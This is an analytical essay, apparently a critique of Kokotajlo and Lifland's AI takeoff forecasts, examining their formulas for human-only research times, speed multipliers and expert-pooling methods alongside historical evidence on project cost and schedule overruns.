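Those power laws had exponents of 1 and 1.2. With an exponent of 1, the number of tasks falls in inverse proportion to the number of days. The total would be infinite if this continued forever, so the fit can only hold over a limited range. The tasks are also far smaller than an AI milestone, and many probably waited because people were busy with something else. A company whose whole staff is working towards an SAR would have fewer such delays, though its researchers might still wait for chips or for one another.

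Whole projects are a closer match. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so about half the projects stayed within budget, but the mean was 1.8. The most extreme project had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

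Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, among 4,677 projects with usable cost data, ratios above 2 followed a power law, with the number of projects falling by a factor of about 2.5 each time the ratio doubled. Statistical tests rejected the lognormal but not the power law, and a direct comparison also favored the power law.

They had schedule data for 962 projects, and again report a power law as the best fit, with a thinner tail. Each time the ratio of actual to planned duration doubled, the number of projects exceeding it fell by a factor of about 4.9. This implies that about 3% of the projects that overran by more than 8% took more than five times as long as planned. They describe detailed tests against the lognormal only for costs, so the evidence against a lognormal for time is weaker.

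Flyvbjerg and colleagues, however, report an earlier study in which Todd Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution. He analyzed 106 software projects at one company, which took twice as long as estimated on average. But he was rejecting a normal distribution, not a power law, and 106 projects include too few extreme cases to distinguish a lognormal from a distribution with a heavier tail.

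Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest why the tail might be heavier than a lognormal's. The multiplication argument assumes that the factors are independent, but in a large computer system, a fault in one component can force changes in others. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each, in which one random component overran and caused problems in the components that depended on it. The largest overruns were consistent with a power law, even though the overrun that started each chain came from a uniform distribution. Such chains can therefore produce a heavy tail, but they partly assumed the pattern of connections in the simulation.

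AI research has connections of this kind. A flaw in a training method can spoil the experiments that relied on it, and researchers may have to repeat months of work. This is a reason to suspect that the lognormal for SC to SAR has too thin a tail. The tail also lost probability when Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their mixture of cases with a single curve.

The comparison is limited because Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns relative to a plan, not durations. Their results therefore describe the shape of estimation errors, and are relevant if an expert's median for an AI milestone resembles a project manager's estimate. Experts' ranges may also be too narrow for other reasons. Another limit is that most IT projects aim to build something that people already know is possible.

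The data leave out canceled projects, because few organizations keep track of what those would have cost. For an AI milestone, the equivalent would be leaving out cases where the researchers never succeed. A forecaster who used the power law from completed projects would still need to add a separate probability of that outcome.

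## Extrapolating to later milestones

The slow end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval is about seven times the fast end for SC to SAR, and about 400,000 times the fast end for SIAR to ASI. They calculated the latter range with a formula, using guesses for a few inputs. The same formula produced the medians of 19 and 95 years and their intervals. In his AXRP interview, Lifland said that Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the human-only times and that he made "some rough extrapolations" from them to cover more milestones.

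### Counting doublings

The formula uses research stock, the total research effort accumulated so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the stock multiplies the AI's research skill by the same amount. After ten years of work, the next such improvement takes ten more years, the one after that 20, and the next 40.

They combine this with the definition of an SIAR, whose lead over the best researcher is the square of the best researcher's lead over the median. If the best researcher is five times as good as the median, an SIAR is 25 times as good as the best. That is two fivefold improvements, so getting from an SAR to an SIAR takes twice as many doublings as getting from an automated median researcher to an SAR.

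Suppose the stock is 10 years when an AI can first replace the company's median researcher, and the human staff need *X* more years to build an SAR. Their stock grows by a factor of (10 + *X*)/10. Twice as many doublings means growing by the square of that factor:

- stock at SAR = 10 + *X*
- stock at SIAR = (10 + *X*) × ((10 + *X*)/10)² = (10 + *X*)³/100
- time from SAR to SIAR = (10 + *X*)³/100 − (10 + *X*)

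Kokotajlo and Lifland write the formula with logarithms, but their version gives the same answers. Their median for *X* is 5 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

| *X* (years) | Stock at SAR | Stock at SIAR | Time from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13.3 | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 15 | 33.8 | 19 years |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 years |
| 25 | 35 | 429 | 394 years |

The results for 1, 5 and 25 years almost exactly match the published 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of 2.3, 19 and 380. The small difference at the 90th percentile probably comes from random sampling in the simulation.

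If returns didn't diminish, a gap twice as large would take twice as long, or 10 years at the median and 50 at the 90th percentile. Diminishing returns add about nine years to the median and more than 300 to the 90th percentile. The cube in the formula causes this by turning a 25-fold range for *X* into a 170-fold range for the next step. It also makes the mean of the distribution about 1,700 years.

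### Where the five years and the ten years come from

To estimate *X*, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with their estimate of four years from SC to SAR and add the time between the automated median researcher and the SC. They expect the first SC to have the research taste of someone at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. Its superb coding partly makes up for that, so they think an AI could replace the median researcher up to three months before the SC.

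They then convert those three months into three human-only years, because an SC makes research go five times as fast. But three months at five times the human pace is only 15 months of human work. The mistake makes little difference, since four years plus half of 15 months is 4.6 years, close to the 5 they used. Using 4.6 would lower the result from 19 years to 16.5.

The research stock matters more. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it at 10 years, which they call a quick estimate based on the work done before 2025 and the time from then until about March 2027. They use exactly 10 in every run of the simulation, so the published interval includes no uncertainty about this number.

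| Stock at the automated median researcher | SAR to SIAR if *X* = 5 | SAR to SIAR if *X* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30 years | 1,050 years |
| 10 years | 19 years | 394 years |
| 20 years | 14 years | 183 years |

A smaller stock makes the next step longer, because five more years of work then count as a larger advance, and the next step requires two more advances of that size. With a stock of five years, five more years of work is a full doubling, so the next step takes two doublings, from 10 years to 40. With a stock of 20, the same five years is only about a third of a doubling, so the next step goes from 25 years to about 39.

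A stock of 10 may be too high because Kokotajlo and Lifland count it in years of research at the 2025 pace, while *X* is in years of work by the larger staff they project for 2027. If that staff worked at twice the 2025 pace, the stock would be only five years of its work, and the formula would give 30 years instead of 19. If research effort had long grown by 50% a year, all past research would add up to about two and a half years at the latest pace, and the formula would give about 60 years. But a forecaster who counted earlier work in statistics and computer science might defend a larger stock.

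Three forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the time from SAR to SIAR, with a combined median of 11.5 years and an 80% interval of 1.75 to 27 years. Their median is within a factor of two of Kokotajlo and Lifland's, but their upper end is one-fourteenth of theirs. FutureSearch gives a 10% chance of more than 27 years, compared with about 43% under Kokotajlo and Lifland's distribution for *X*, since the formula gives 27 years when *X* is 6.3.

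Part of the difference comes from FutureSearch's assumption that an SAR arrives in 2027, which rules out some cases where research is slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a strong correlation (0.8) between *X* and the time from SC to SAR, so the second step would tend to be long in those cases too. But even if FutureSearch's assumption ruled out only the cases with the highest values of *X*, the formula would still give about a one-in-three chance of more than 27 years.

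Someone who finds 25 years believable for the first step but 394 unbelievable for the second has to narrow the range for *X*, raise the stock or reject the rule that equal improvements take equal doublings. The formula is useful for exposing that conflict, but it can't show which belief is wrong.

### From SIAR to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the last gap, to ASI, in jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. An ASI has to surpass the best person in the whole field of AI research, not just at one company, and they estimate that this takes a bit less than one jump. It also has to surpass the best person in every other cognitive field. They add about half a jump for this because they think much of its skill would transfer.

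That makes about 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. They say they raised it because they expect the return on research effort to be increasing, but an increasing return would be a reason to lower the number. Elsewhere they say the return falls as AI nears the limits of intelligence, so "increasing" is probably a slip.

If *J* is the number of jumps, the formula is:

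- growth in stock per jump = stock at SIAR / stock at SAR
- time from SIAR to ASI = stock at SIAR × (growth per jump)^*J* − stock at SIAR

The printed formula has unbalanced brackets, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say it has the same structure as the formula for the previous gap, which implies this reading. Their results also support it. Drawing *X* and *J* independently from lognormal distributions with the stated intervals gives a median of about 95 years and an 80% interval from about 2.6 years to a million, close to the published interval of 2.4 years to a million. Jurkovic and Lifland released the simulation code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* and invited others to run it with their own parameters.

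With *X* at 5, the stock is 15 years at SAR and 33.75 at SIAR, so it grows by a factor of 2.25 per jump. For 1.5 jumps, the time is 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years. The table gives the result for other inputs.

| *X* (years) | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 years | 4.4 years | 42 years |
| 5 | 9 years | 80 years | 15,000 years |
| 10 | 41 years | 560 years | 2.6 million years |
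| 25 | 480 years | 18,000 years | 62 billion years |

The times can be extreme because the estimate raises one uncertain number to the power of another, and neither has to be extreme by itself. An *X* of 10 years is well inside its interval, with a 29% chance that the true value is higher, but with 7.5 jumps it gives millions of years. With both inputs at their 90th percentiles, the result is more than four times the age of the universe. The distribution of times has a heavier tail than any power law, and its mean is infinite.

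The research stock matters here too. With *X* at 5 and 1.5 jumps, the time is 80 years for a stock of 10 years, 280 for a stock of 5, and 37 for a stock of 20.

The number of jumps is the weakest input. An ASI must have the same lead in every field that a SIAR has in AI research, so the upper end of 7.5 jumps must mostly represent doubt about how well research skill transfers to other fields. Nobody has estimated this transfer in doublings of research effort. FutureSearch gave no estimate for the gap between a SIAR and an ASI, so there is no second estimate for comparison.

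### What a million years can mean

Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves doubt the million-year figure, but they couldn't trim it as an isolated outlier, because the same distribution gives about a 31% chance of more than 1,000 years.

Their defence is that software progress might nearly stop without more computing power. This could be right if researchers find better algorithms mainly by adapting old ones to larger computers, an argument they discuss among the objections to their forecast.

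*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers some evidence against such a standstill. It estimates how far researchers' labor can replace the computing power used in research, and in its baseline result the two substitute readily for each other. But in the human-only case, the staff and the chips both stay fixed, so the result is more informative about what a sudden abundance of AI researchers could do than about how long a fixed staff would take.

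Another possibility is that software has a maximum efficiency. The default limit is 10,000 times today's efficiency in GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, and a trillion times in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. If the chips can't run an ASI even with the best possible software, the human-only time is infinite.

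The formula can't produce an answer of "never", because each doubling of the stock brings the same improvement, without limit. An estimate of a million years is a poor substitute for a separate probability of "never", since it suggests that researchers would eventually succeed.

The million-year figure may also just mean that the formula no longer applies. In the median case, the step from automated median researcher to SAR covers only 0.6 of a doubling, from 10 years of stock to 15. A million years after the SIAR adds about 15 more doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the return on effort should fall over time, but they hold it constant because they expect the effect to be small "on short timescales". However, the return depends on how much research has already been done, and the formula covers decades or millennia of research even if takeoff takes little calendar time.

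Correcting this would make the times even longer. But over thousands of years, the staff might find entirely new approaches that made progress easy again, which would shorten the times. The figure of a million is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

### The return on research effort

The parameter *r* is the number of times the AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of research stock. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred it from their guess that going from automated median researcher to SAR would take five years, rather than measuring it. Those five years take the stock from 10 to 15 years, which is 0.585 doublings. They treat the improvement in ability as about fivefold, or 2.32 doublings, so *r* is 2.32 / 0.585, or about 4. If the step took ten years instead, *r* would be 2.3.

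*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) says that *r* was "crudely estimated" in this way. A value of 4 therefore restates the five-year guess and does not independently support it.

Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and Kokotajlo and Lifland report that he later lowered it to 1.2. The table shows the human-only times each value would give, assuming a stock of 10 years and a fivefold improvement in the first step. The last column is for research that the AI does.

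| *r* | Median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR | Time for each doubling of ability, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 years | 18 years | 0.59 |
| 2 | 12 years | 89 years | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | 28 years | 520 years | 0.89 |

To double the AI's ability, the stock has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of ability therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but researchers who are twice as good do the same amount of research in half the time. As a result, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1 if *r* is above 1, so progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, while progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

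Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer a higher value because Davidson mainly measures progress by how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. They think he should also consider how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new AI, which could be a far larger number. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would never play as well as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Old algorithms may likewise never reach some new abilities, however much computing power they have. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't enough.

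The argument is a good reason to expect Davidson's first method to miss something, but it doesn't imply a particular number. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this kind of progress is harder to measure. The values also aren't in quite the same units. According to the *Dec 2025 update*, Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra parallel researchers, while the AI Futures Project prefers to measure the quality of research taste.

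Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that *r* is probably lower, near or below 1, after allowing for the computing power and data that research needs. If *r* were exactly 1, the first step in the table would take 40 years and the second 1,200. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain, partly because the available data are poor measures of research effort and its results.

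Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast doesn't keep *r* at 4. The *Dec 2025 update* gives *r* in the original model as 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. The published medians imply nearly the same values. From SAR to SIAR, the progress multiplier rises tenfold while the stock grows from 15 years to 34, so *r* is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, the multiplier rises eightfold while the stock grows from 34 years to 129, so *r* is 1.56.

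The drop in *r* from 4 to 2.8 is mostly because they count only research taste in the later step, expecting engineering skill to matter little by then. They treat the first step, from median researcher to SAR, as a fivefold improvement, so a step twice as large should be 25-fold. But the best researcher's taste is only 3.25 times as good as the median researcher's, so they raise the multiplier only tenfold for the larger step. Using 3.25 for the first step as well would give an *r* of 2.9 instead of 4, which is much closer to Davidson's earlier estimate.

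The model that replaced the forecast uses the speed at which AI has passed through the human range in other fields to estimate how quickly research taste improves. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the previous one if only research taste improves.

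## Combining forecasters and stages, and converting the result to dates

To turn the human-only time for each gap into a date, a forecaster has to combine the answers of experts who disagree, add up the times, and divide by a multiplier that keeps rising as AI improves. Forecasters can do each step in more than one way.

### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose one expert gives an 80% interval of 1 to 4 years for how long a gap would take, and another gives 5 to 20 years. If both distributions are lognormal, their medians are 2 and 10 years.

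The forecaster can average the experts' probabilities, a method called a linear pool. Expert A gives a 90% chance of finishing within four years and expert B gives about 5%, so their average is about 47%. Or she can average their percentiles. The medians of 2 and 10 years average to 6 years, and the 10th percentiles of 1 and 5 years average to 3 years.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
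|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Expert B | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Averaged probabilities (linear pool) | 1.3 years | 4.5 years | 15.8 years |
| Averaged percentiles | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 8.9 years |

Averaging the experts' probabilities, known as a linear pool, gives a much wider interval than averaging their percentiles. The top of the interval is 12 times the bottom for the linear pool and four times for the averaged percentiles, the same ratio as for each expert alone. Both methods give a mean of 6.9 years, but the standard deviation is 6.7 years for the linear pool and 4.0 for the averaged percentiles. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that the variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, while averaging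 percentiles removes the variation between experts.

Whether to keep that variation depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging should cancel it if they are like noisy instruments measuring the same thing, but the combined forecast should show it if they disagree because the answer is uncertain. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* recommends choosing on this basis when nobody can compare the forecasts with outcomes, as when epidemiologists project the effect of a policy that no government adopts. Human-only times can't be compared with outcomes either. One expert may expect a scientific obstacle between SC and SAR while another expects none. This favors the linear pool, because averaging their percentiles would describe a medium-sized obstacle that neither believes in.

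Evidence from forecasts with known outcomes is mixed. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, found that averaging percentiles worked better than averaging probabilities for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* found that averaging percentiles did worse in 49 studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities. It gave the narrowest distributions, and in 28 of the studies a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated. These studies are probably the closer comparison for estimates of research time, since economists forecast growth repeatedly and soon learn how they did.

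A smaller variance doesn't guarantee a narrower 80% interval when the forecasts are very skewed. For the gap from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90th percentile of 380 years and FutureSearch gives 27. Averaging those percentiles gives about 200 years, but a linear pool of the two forecasts has a 90th percentile of about 120, because the forecast with the 380-year percentile supplies only half of the pool's probability.

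Another option is to take the median of the experts' probabilities. Adamczewski did this for the surveys of AI researchers because the median gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years (quoted in Grilo, 2025, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*). This works for an odd number of experts, but with four, the forecaster has to average the middle two and must again choose between averaging probabilities and averaging years. The median also hides disagreement. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, but the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%.

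The logarithmic pool in the table multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them. For two experts, it takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to total 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that this typically beats the linear pool on real data. But if any expert gives an outcome zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero. For example, if one expert gave no chance that an SC would already be an SAR, the pooled chance would be zero even though Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 15%.

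### Weights and small panels

The forecaster can also give some experts more weight. Cooke's method scores experts on test questions and uses the scores as weights in a linear pool. TU Delft's *Averaging quantiles*, part of a course on Cooke's method, stresses that the method averages whole distributions, not percentiles.

If expert A earned three times the weight of expert B, the pooled median would fall from 4.5 years to 2.5. The 90th percentile would fall proportionally less, from about 16 years to 11.5, because expert B, who expects a long wait, still has a quarter of the weight. An expert with a modest weight can therefore have little effect on the median and still determine most of the right tail.

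In a small panel, one forecaster can set the 90th percentile of the pooled forecast. For example, if one of four equally weighted forecasters gives a 40% chance of a very long delay and the others give none, the pooled chance is 10%, which accounts for everything above the 90th percentile.

FutureSearch's panels were about this size. Four of its forecasters estimated the calendar time from SC to SAR, three estimated the next gap, and two estimated the gaps between RE-Bench and an SC. Such panels are too small to show what forecasters in general believe, and they are a poor basis for weighting members by performance unless each member has a long record on other questions.

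The medians can still show where forecasters disagree. For SAR to SIAR, FutureSearch's median was 11.5 years of human-only work but one year of calendar time, implying that AI would make research roughly 11 or 12 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians of 19 years and 0.3 years imply a factor of about 64. FutureSearch's panel expected less work but a longer wait, so it disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about the speedup.

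### Adding up the stages

Adding the medians of several stages usually underestimates the median total. Suppose two stages each take 1, 4 or 16 months, with equal probability. Each has a median of 4 months, so the medians add up to 8. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 5, 5, 8, 17, 17, 20, 20 and 32 months, which have a median of 17. A long stage takes 12 months more than the median, while a short one takes only 3 months less, so one long stage pushes the total above 8 months even if the other is short.

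This calculation assumes that the stages are independent. If both always took the same time, the total would be 2, 8 or 32 months, with a one-in-three chance of each. The median would fall to 8 months, but the chances of 2 months and 32 months would each triple from one in nine. Correlation makes the total more uncertain because a short stage is less likely to offset a long one. It also brings the median total closer to the sum of the stages' medians.

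The medians of the seven gaps between RE-Bench and an SC add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. If all the gaps are lognormal and have the correlation of 0.7 that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, Lifland's median total is about 53 months and Jurkovic's is about 39. These totals are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, before any speedup from AI.

A forecaster combining the three sources should add up each source's gaps before pooling the totals. A simulation can do this by choosing one source at random for each run and using all its gaps. FutureSearch gave the longest median for every gap except the time horizon, and Jurkovic never gave a longer median than Lifland. If the simulation chose a source separately for each gap, short estimates from one source would often offset long estimates from another, and the total would look more certain than it should.

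The takeoff forecast shows the same effect in calendar time. Its median times for the three gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months, but its median date for ASI is 13 months after the SC.

Subtracting medians causes the opposite mistake. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at almost everything were three years apart, but his median time between the two was about 1.25 years. Someone who subtracted the dates would think he expected a much slower takeoff than he did.

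The takeoff forecast assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027. To get a date without that assumption, a forecaster has to draw an arrival date for the SC in each run and decide whether it should affect the time to later milestones. Lifland thinks it should, because if an SC turns out to need little research, the later milestones probably do too. Kokotajlo is less sure, and suggests in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that a late SC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

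### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers are 5 for an SC, 25 for an SAR, 250 for a SIAR and 2,000 for an ASI.

For the SC, they guess that coding itself would go about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimate how much abundant coding labor would help in other ways:

- switching all the chips to the most urgent project: 1.5 to 3 times as fast
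- running smaller experiments: 1.2 to 2
- wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs: 1.2 to 2
- designing experiments that test more at once: 1.1 to 1.5
- relying on copies that share the same blind spots: 0.8 to 1

The product is about 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call a guess. In the companion forecast, Jurkovic's median for the same quantity was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5.

Extending this method to the SAR gives 417, which they reject because it "feels too high". They rely instead on two methods that give 26 and 24. One starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, then adjusts for there being more of them, for all of them being as good as the best, and for their being less diverse. The other starts with estimates, from five current or former employees of leading AI companies, of how much faster progress would be with 30 fast copies of everyone.

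Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed, and they treat the agreement as support for 25. But both methods multiply by the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. That factor comes from their survey of eight people, and an error in it would shift both results in the same direction.

The estimate of 26 also depends on how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies uses more computing power. The adjustment is reasonable, but keeping 60% would raise the estimate to about 50.

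For the SIAR, they multiply by ten, the square of the advantage in research taste that their survey found. The same reasoning would make an ASI about 18 times as fast as a SIAR, but they reduce this to eight because they expect diminishing returns.

### Dividing by a rising multiplier

The multiplier rises during each gap as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it rises exponentially, so it grows by the same percentage over each equal share of the human-only work. Halfway through the work from SAR to SIAR, the multiplier is √(25 × 250), or about 79.

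If *H* is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, adding up the time for each small share of the work gives:

- calendar time = *H*/*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

For SAR to SIAR, dividing 19 years by the starting multiplier of 25 gives 0.76 years. Multiplying that by the rest of the formula, 0.9 / 2.303 (0.39), accounts for the rising multiplier and gives a calendar time of 0.30 years.

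| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, if not zero | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years, including the chance of zero |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

For the first gap, using the median of 3.4 years that includes the chance of zero gives 0.34 years, which also matches.

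The published 80% interval for SAR to SIAR is 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts a human-only time of 2.3 years to 0.04 years, as published, but it converts 380 years to about 6. An upper bound of 5.6 years also fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90th percentile for the SIAR's arrival, which is 2034, about seven years after the SC.

The multiplier shortens the calendar time but does not reduce the forecast's percentage uncertainty, because any error in the human-only time changes the calendar time in the same proportion. If the work from SAR to SIAR would take humans 38 years instead of 19, the calendar time doubles from 0.30 years to 0.59.

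Errors in the later gaps add less calendar time. Each extra year of human-only work adds about 36 days between SC and SAR, six days between SAR and SIAR, and 15 hours between SIAR and ASI, so a forecast can include 95 years of very uncertain work and still have a median of two months for it. At the fast end, 2.4 years of work from SIAR to ASI would take a day and a half. The formula has no minimum time for training a new model, so results this short aren't believable.

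The multipliers are also uncertain, but Kokotajlo and Lifland used fixed values because they lacked time to model that uncertainty. Their method that gives a multiplier of 26 for the SAR has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the SIAR is always ten times as fast as the SAR, 19 years of work would take 11 months at the low end of that interval and less than three weeks at the high end. The published range of dates does not include any of this uncertainty.

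The exponential rise is also a choice, and it doesn't quite fit the 19-year estimate, which assumes that each doubling of the research stock improves the AI by the same factor. That assumption would raise the multiplier faster early in the gap. Using it for the multiplier gives about 0.25 years instead of 0.30. The difference grows with longer work, and 394 years of work gives about four years instead of six.

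### Two faults in the companion model

The companion forecast of when an SC would arrive also used a rising multiplier, but its code miscalculated the rise. A multiplier of 1 means that AI gives no help, so Lifland and Jurkovic meant to increase only the part above 1. If the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 when the SC arrives, the part above 1 grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through the work, that part should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code did not subtract the 1, so it used a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

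The bug made early AI systems look far more useful than intended and moved the median date for an SC about nine months too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes half of the difference between the old and new estimates of early speedups to this bug, and the other half to the intended method, which was more optimistic than its replacement.

The same slip would hardly matter in the takeoff forecast, where the multiplier starts at 5. Subtracting 1 before calculating the rise would lengthen the step from SC to SAR by about 2%.

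The original model's other fault was that it ignored diminishing returns. Suppose a company's researchers can triple the efficiency of its software in a year without AI. Later, when they have used up the easier ideas, a year of the same work improves efficiency only 1.7-fold. AI that doubles their speed would then bring the yearly improvement back to about threefold. The original model would have predicted a ninefold improvement, because it applied the doubling to the earlier pace.

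Lifland gave AXRP the extreme example of an AI that makes research go a million times as fast, which would still make little progress if software were already almost as efficient as it could be, but would make enormous progress if it were brought back to today. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model to account for diminishing returns. This delayed his median date for an SC by 13 months in the version that extends the time horizon trend and by eight months in the version that adds up gaps.

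Lifland argues that this fault doesn't affect the division of human-only years, because both numbers describe the same stage of research. The 19 years from SAR to SIAR already include the extra work of finding scarcer ideas.

The argument depends on the human-only estimate correctly reflecting how hard the work has become. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate diminishing returns for the later gaps, but for SC to SAR they rely on intuition to account for them. If they were picturing today's pace of discovery when they chose four years, the human-only estimate would contain the same mistake.

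### Can the multipliers get that large?

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman uses Amdahl's law to argue against the large multipliers. For a multiplier of 250, the activities that AI cannot speed up must make up less than 0.4% of the original work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better research taste can compensate for slow steps, because choosing experiments that are ten times as valuable makes progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment takes as long as before. Newman, who had not yet learned how much the milestones cover, answers that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas research includes many different activities and better choices won't make up for every slow one.

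The total time depends heavily on whether the multiplier keeps rising. If it stopped rising at 25, the 19 years from SAR to SIAR would take nine months and the 95 years from SIAR to ASI would take 3.8 years. With 0.3 years for the first gap, the medians would add up to almost five years instead of nine months.

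## How accurate estimates of research duration have been

People tend to finish their own projects later than they predicted, so a four-year estimate for human researchers alone may be too short. But AI has reached many milestones earlier than AI researchers predicted, so the estimate may be too long.

### People's own projects

Psychologists call the first pattern the planning fallacy. People predict that their own project will finish sooner than it does, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their undergraduate theses. On average, the students predicted they would hand in the thesis in 33.9 days but took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long. Those averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

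The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within the time they had predicted. Estimators also imagine research going badly when they set the 90th percentile of a human-only time, so that figure could be too low as well.

Students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Multiplying every prediction by 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing the students' predicted order.

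In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. They were 74% sure of their predictions on average but met only 37% of them. Telling some of them that researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the optimism. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for finishing the work, while only 7% were about past experience and 3% about problems that might come up.

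Students fit their theses around the rest of their lives, and some of the delay was probably procrastination. A company's full-time staff would be delayed less by either. But Thomas found in doctoral research that people estimated a task's length more accurately if they had already done all or much of the same task, and nobody has that experience with building an SAR.

### Industrial, military and software projects

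*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a RAND Corporation study, compared early estimates of when ten weapon systems would come into use with the dates when they did. All ten were late, by an average of two years. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as predicted, with an average of 1.5.

The contractors had a reason to give optimistic estimates, since they wanted their projects approved and faced little penalty for missing the estimates. A forecaster who isn't seeking approval for a project doesn't have this motive, but the students didn't have it either.

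Costs overran by more than time did. Marshall and Meckling report two sets of figures, by different analysts, for the unit production costs of 22 systems. After adjustment for inflation and the number of units built, the latest figures averaged 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest estimates, depending on the set. The overruns were larger for more ambitious projects. Systems that technical experts classed as a small advance cost 1.3 or 1.4 times the estimate, while those classed as a large advance cost 3.4 or 5.0 times. Time estimates also tended to be less accurate for more ambitious projects, and an SAR would be a very ambitious one.

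Schedule overruns can understate how much extra work a project needed, because managers can add people when it turns out to be harder than expected and finish only somewhat late. In a 1962 study of twelve American weapons programs, Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer found that development took 1.36 times as long as predicted but cost 3.2 times as much. A human-only estimate holds the staff and the chips fixed, so any extra work takes extra time. If all the extra money in those programs paid for extra work, a fixed staff would have needed about 3.2 times as long as predicted.

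Civilian laboratories also estimated costs badly. *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) covers 144 projects at five laboratories. At one chemical company, a quarter of the projects cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. Even the most accurate initial estimates, at another company, explained only 25% of the variation in cost. Failed projects overran by more than successful ones, so a record of only successful projects makes estimates look more accurate than they were.

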